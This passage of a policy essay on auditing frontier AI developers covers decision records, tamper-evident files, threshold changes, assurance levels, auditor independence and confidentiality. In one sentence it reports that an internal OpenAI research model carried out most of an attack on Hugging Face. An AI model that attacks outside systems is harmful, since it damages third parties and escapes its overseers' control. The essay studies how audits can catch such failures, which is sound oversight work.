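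Scored predictions need fewer reviewers, because nobody has to judge whether a model that scored 62 passed a threshold of 70. But they still need reviewers when a forecast depends on what caused an event, as Abaluck's sample forecast about a biological attack does. Forster's 30 doctors disagreed on a similar question.

With fixed standards, experts disagree before decisions are made instead of after. A regulator could ask 20 biologists separately where a threshold should be, and publish the spread of their answers along with the threshold it chose. The biologists may disagree as much as any other reviewers, but every developer would then face the same threshold, so none would get a stricter reviewer than its rival.

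Disagreement among reviewers affects substantive review most, and the best remedy is to punish only clear departures from the reasonable range. Suppose a regulator picks reviewers at random, and half of all qualified people would fault a particular decision. A majority of a three-person panel would find against the developer 50 percent of the time, which is no fairer than a coin toss. Requiring ten votes out of twelve would cut that to 2 percent, while still penalising 89 percent of developers whose decisions nine in ten qualified people would fault.

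In the original biology example, the five experts split three to two in the developer's favour, so a penalty for relying on the score would be hard to defend. The refusal to spend two days rerunning an unfinished test would probably draw far more criticism, and a regulator could check this by asking twelve people. If the panel split, the regulator could still order stronger filters without imposing a fine.

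The reviewers' reasons matter as well as how many of them agree, as in *Bolitho*. If only one reviewer in twelve spots the mistake in how the virologists took the test, the other eleven need to see the test records and grade the decision again.

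## Whether auditors can see the real reasons and are free to report them

Twelve careful reviewers can all reach the wrong finding if the file leaves out why the developer acted as it did. In one version of the invented example, the chief executive refused to spend two days rerunning an unfinished biology test because a competitor was about to launch. If nobody wrote that down, the file would look ordinary, with a score of 62, a threshold of 70 and a signature.

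An auditor can report the real reason only if some trace of it exists and the developer lets the auditor find it. The auditor also has to be free to publish an unwelcome finding.

### What a decision record should contain

CIFiR, the American committee on accounting judgments, wanted companies to document their reasoning as they made each judgment. An AI developer should finish the record of its reasoning before the release, while nobody knows how the decision will turn out. The hypothetical developer's record could fit on one page.

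| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 70 out of 100, in force since March, with the virologists' test records |
| Evidence | A score of 62, but the model ran out of time on a third of the questions |
| Stated probabilities | 30 percent that a full rerun would score 70 or more; 15 percent that paid attackers would get past the filters within 90 days |
| Dissent | Two of five outside experts think the test understates the model; full memo enclosed |
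| Who decided | The chief executive, against the advice of the head of biological testing |
| What would change the decision | A rerun score of 70 or more |

A chief executive who signs this page admits that a two-day test has a 30 percent chance of reversing the decision. If the executive still refused to run the test, a reviewer could compare the refusal with the executive's account of what mattered. The developer could also run the full test after release and score the forecast, even if nothing went wrong.

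The record should include the experts' memo verbatim, because a manager could truthfully summarise it as "two experts raised concerns about test conditions", and a reader would not learn that the model had run out of time.

Real records can be thin in places. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that specialists document their findings and collect internal comments, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final determination. The company may write less about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This saves effort when the question matters less to the release, but if the safeguards later fail, a reviewer will want to know how dangerous the company thought the model was.

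### Files written to please an auditor

Staff who expect an auditor to read a file have a reason to write it for the auditor. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering finished audit files. Some staff had learned from stolen information which audits the PCAOB's inspectors planned to examine, and had improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

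A developer can easily make late changes to a file detectable. Software can compute a short fingerprint from the file, and changing a single word changes the fingerprint. If the developer sends the fingerprint to a regulator on the day of release, the regulator learns nothing about the contents but can later check that nobody has edited them. The regulator should accept only one fingerprint per decision. Otherwise a developer could prepare a cautious version and a confident one, then produce whichever looked better.

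None of this ensures that the record gives the real reasons. The chief executive could write that a rerun was unnecessary because the filters were strong, and mention the competitor only in a private message. Staff may also learn to leave no messages. A federal judge, ruling in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid a paper trail. Google had trained employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, and it deleted many internal chats after a day unless someone chose to keep them.

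Auditors therefore need to compare the record with evidence that its writer did not prepare for them. They could ask the two dissenting experts separately what the developer told them, or check whether anyone had mentioned the strength of the filters before the chief executive needed a reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends pre-registration, a practice from science in which researchers write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results.

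### Changing a threshold as a model gets close to it

Even a complete record is of limited use if the developer can move the threshold. Suppose a half-trained version of the model scores 71, and the developer then raises the threshold from 70 to 75. The finished model scores 72, which is below the new threshold, so the file is in order.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to amend a threshold. If the hypothetical developer discovered that its virologists had answered only their favourite questions, it ought to lower the 70 to about 50. A developer may also need to clarify a threshold's wording. Anthropic's threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth in AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 the company specified that it meant the growth in abilities.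 The choice mattered because staff later estimated that their own work had sped up by far more than a factor of two.

A change the following month was harder to defend. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its higher biological and chemical threshold. The system card for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic published two days later, prints both versions side by side.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
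| Who gets the help | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, through every stage from design to release |
| Possible harm | Far beyond Covid-19 | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |

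Anthropic called this a "clarification" in the system card, but wrote in its change log that the update "revises" the threshold to track the danger better (Anthropic, 2026). "Revises" is more accurate, because a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing a leading specialist could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

The blog post *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* calls the new version "strictly harder" to pass and objects that a well-funded state might manage with second-tier virologists. The new version is probably harder overall, but "strictly" is wrong, because the new wording also counts weapons that are less deadly than those the old wording counted.

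The change doesn't seem to be why Opus 4.8 fell below the threshold. Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the old threshold, and the blog post's writer understood that Opus 4.8 had not crossed it either. A second critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, is less sure, because Opus 4.8 beat Mythos on two of the chemical and biological tests. It also doubts that Anthropic was right to skip new evaluations when the threshold had just changed.

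The new wording matters more for later models. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the reworded higher threshold, and a reviewer could reasonably ask how the company would have judged it under the old wording.

In one earlier example, from May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to cover "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, about a week before announcing that it was applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. In another, from 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. Its reason, that rushed tests are worse, was sensible, but a developer that relaxes a bright-line rule after breaking it weakens one of the few promises an auditor can easily check.

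Anthropic's website lists five versions of the policy that took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The February version was a complete rewrite. According to GovAI, the old policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The April version contains a much weaker statement, that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

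Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, as its models approached or reached thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The day after concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI disclosed this rather than waiting for a more convenient threshold. The disclosure put its judgment on record, with a date, before anyone could know how the release would go.

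Most of the suspicion would disappear if a developer that loosens a threshold had to report results under both the old and new wordings for every model already in training. In the example above, readers would learn that the model scored 72, over the old threshold and under the new one, and could judge the developer's reasons for themselves. Illinois will require developers to publish a justification for material changes, but a developer can write a justification more easily than it can explain away a second result.

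### How much an auditor can conclude from what it sees

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence a reader can place in the findings. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Three weeks of testing found no sign of a particular ability |
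| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments, more of the model's workings | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, and internal messages about safety | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed |
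| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, computer hardware, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies on direct evidence, so it can detect sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but it assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. Only the two higher levels address deliberate concealment, and AAL-3 could still miss a very sophisticated deception.

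In the case of the refused rerun, an AAL-1 auditor would test the model and might well notice that the biology test was too short, but would probably never see the memo. An AAL-2 auditor who sampled this release would find the memo and the refusal in the decision records. If the chief executive had written only that the filters were strong, only an AAL-3 auditor, who has access to internal messages, could find that the competitor's launch was a reason for the refusal.

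The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. It projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026 and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if investment began quickly. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic came closest to AAL-2 in its length, interviews and internal data, although METR had no access to the unreleased models. Cost is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1, because a $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of the smallest revenue that brings a developer under the Illinois requirement.

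More access doesn't help an auditor who examines the wrong model. A developer may have one well-guarded public model and several internal versions with fewer safeguards. A favourable finding about the public model would be true, but it would mislead readers who took it to describe the whole company. An audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 would have missed the internal research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

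An auditor also needs a response when the company refuses to show it something. WorldCom, an American telephone company that collapsed in 2002, had repeatedly refused to let its auditor, Arthur Andersen, see its computerised general ledger. Andersen accepted the refusals and didn't tell the board's audit committee. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without a good reason. If the hypothetical developer withheld the experts' memo, the auditor would report that it could not support the claim that the model was below the threshold.

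### Auditors inside the company

WorldCom's own internal auditors found the fraud. Cynthia Cooper's team traced billions of dollars of ordinary expenses that the company had recorded as investments. The chief financial officer asked her to delay the work, and she went to the audit committee instead.

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so that the managers they examine can't suppress the findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes internal audits of AI developers at three levels: the model's behaviour, the systems around it such as monitoring and access controls, and the governance behind release decisions. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because attackers keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about governance stay current the longest and cost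 the least to produce.

One argument for having auditors on site is that they can check more often. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic was releasing a new model about every six weeks. At that pace, a yearly outside audit would have to cover eight or nine releases, most of them already replaced. An internal auditor could read each decision record the week it was signed. A routine check of monitoring systems might also have caught Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' chats well before eleven months had passed.

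The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about risk management, but doesn't prescribe who does the work. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a chief audit executive inside the company could bring in outside specialists and keep the most sensitive material with employees. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, internal audit is not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. That seems right, since the board may want an early release as much as the chief executive does. The outside auditor could at least read the internal auditors' reports and ask what the board did about them.

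### What secrecy costs

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public. A detailed account of how a model failed a biological test could help someone make a weapon, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Neither reason justifies hiding the evidence from the auditor, who can read it at the company's offices or on a monitored computer. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", who see the other side's secrets but take no part in commercial decisions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though so far only on small systems.

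Secrecy is a bigger problem at the next step, when everyone else has to decide whether to believe the auditor. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to trust METR. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the board and in some cases to regulators, publishing a summary that the auditor certifies as fair, and sending disputes over redactions to arbitration. A second auditor could also read the unredacted evidence under the same security rules and publish only whether it agreed.

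How hard it is for a developer to obtain a redaction should depend on the reason for it. If the experts' memo describes a dangerous laboratory technique, the developer should remove that passage. The developer has no such reason to hide that two of the five experts objected, that a rerun would have taken two days, or who refused the rerun.

### The Gujarat pollution experiment

An auditor with full access may still prefer not to report what it finds if the company it audits pays its fees. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions for the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, when a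 proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the reform. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

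Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to check plants under the ordinary system. The auditors of those plants did not expect these checks. The readings for airborne particles were the most striking.

| Share of readings | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system, above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Ordinary system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
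| Reformed system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a convenient range for an invented reading because it passes without looking too good to be true. Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The reform cut that share by about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the reformed system still reported far too many readings just below the limit.

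The plants also became cleaner. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, reporting was still more honest under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest firms. The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, back-checks would achieve little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep getting work.

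### Auditors that the developer chooses and pays

The Illinois audit shares the feature that mattered most in Gujarat's ordinary system, since the developer will choose and pay its auditor. The law bars fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still hope that leniency will win it next year's contract. Unpaid reviewers have a milder version of this problem. METR charges Anthropic nothing, but it can't continue its reviews unless Anthropic invites it back.

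Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 percent, and that many may not exist. An auditor could take on other kinds of work, but the small market makes it hard to drop a client.

Cooley notes that Illinois already charges large developers to fund the administration of its law. The state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. It would have only a few qualified firms to choose from, whereas Gujarat had 42, but picking at random from even three would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic took a smaller step in April 2026, when its Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the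 reviewers.

Back-checks would work well for the factual parts of an AI audit. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests, or confirm that the auditor had read the dissenting memo. Back-checks would work less well for judgments. An engineer who measures the same chimney ten days later gets close to the true answer, but a second reviewer who calls an AI system's filters inadequate may simply disagree with the first.

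Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An unfavourable Illinois audit carries no penalty of its own, so reforming the auditors might make reports more truthful without changing what developers do.

Even this audit met resistance. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York first passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, then quietly dropped it after negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Trade groups opposed the Illinois version as premature because certified auditors and agreed methods did not exist yet, though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. NYU Stern suggests that Illinois's emergency agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The agency could start by expecting auditors to read the decision record for every release.

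### Publishing the findings or keeping them confidential

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". The findings might also become evidence in enforcement actions and lawsuits. The firm recommends reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court.

An audit is arguably meant to give regulators a roadmap, but if every admission can become evidence, staff may stop making them, and auditors will have less to find. Medicine and aviation have both protected some kinds of candour for this reason.

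In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), an American court refused to let the family of a dead patient see the minutes of the hospital's staff reviews. It reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another honestly if their words might be used in a malpractice case. Nearly every American state now protects such reviews to some extent. The protection generally covers the reviewers' discussion but not the patient's medical record, so a family can still find out what the doctors did.

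People in aviation learned the value of shared reports from a crash. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of such near misses, removed the names and passed on the lessons. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents, crimes and deliberate violations get no protection.

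Confidentiality can also protect bad work. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, some doctors and officials saw worrying figures about children's heart surgery years before parents did. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died there from 1991 to 1995 than at a typical hospital. Publishing results has drawbacks too. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients. A developer that expected a public grade might similarly steer its auditor away from its riskiest internal model.

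The confidential schemes would not work as well for AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a report about biological filters that were off for eleven months would identify the company to anyone who followed the news. Bristol showed the danger of secrecy among a small group of colleagues, and the frontier AI field is very small. The public also has a stronger claim to know about a danger that could affect everyone than about one surgeon's mistake.

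The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause of a plane crash, but the law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Families can still sue, but they must prove their case from the underlying facts. As a compromise, an AI law could treat an auditor's opinions the same way, while leaving the decision record, test results and logs available to regulators and courts.

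Such a law could also reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reports its own accidental lapse. Anthropic might qualify for its missing filters if it reported them soon after finding out. The chief executive who read the memo and declined the rerun would not qualify, because that choice was deliberate.
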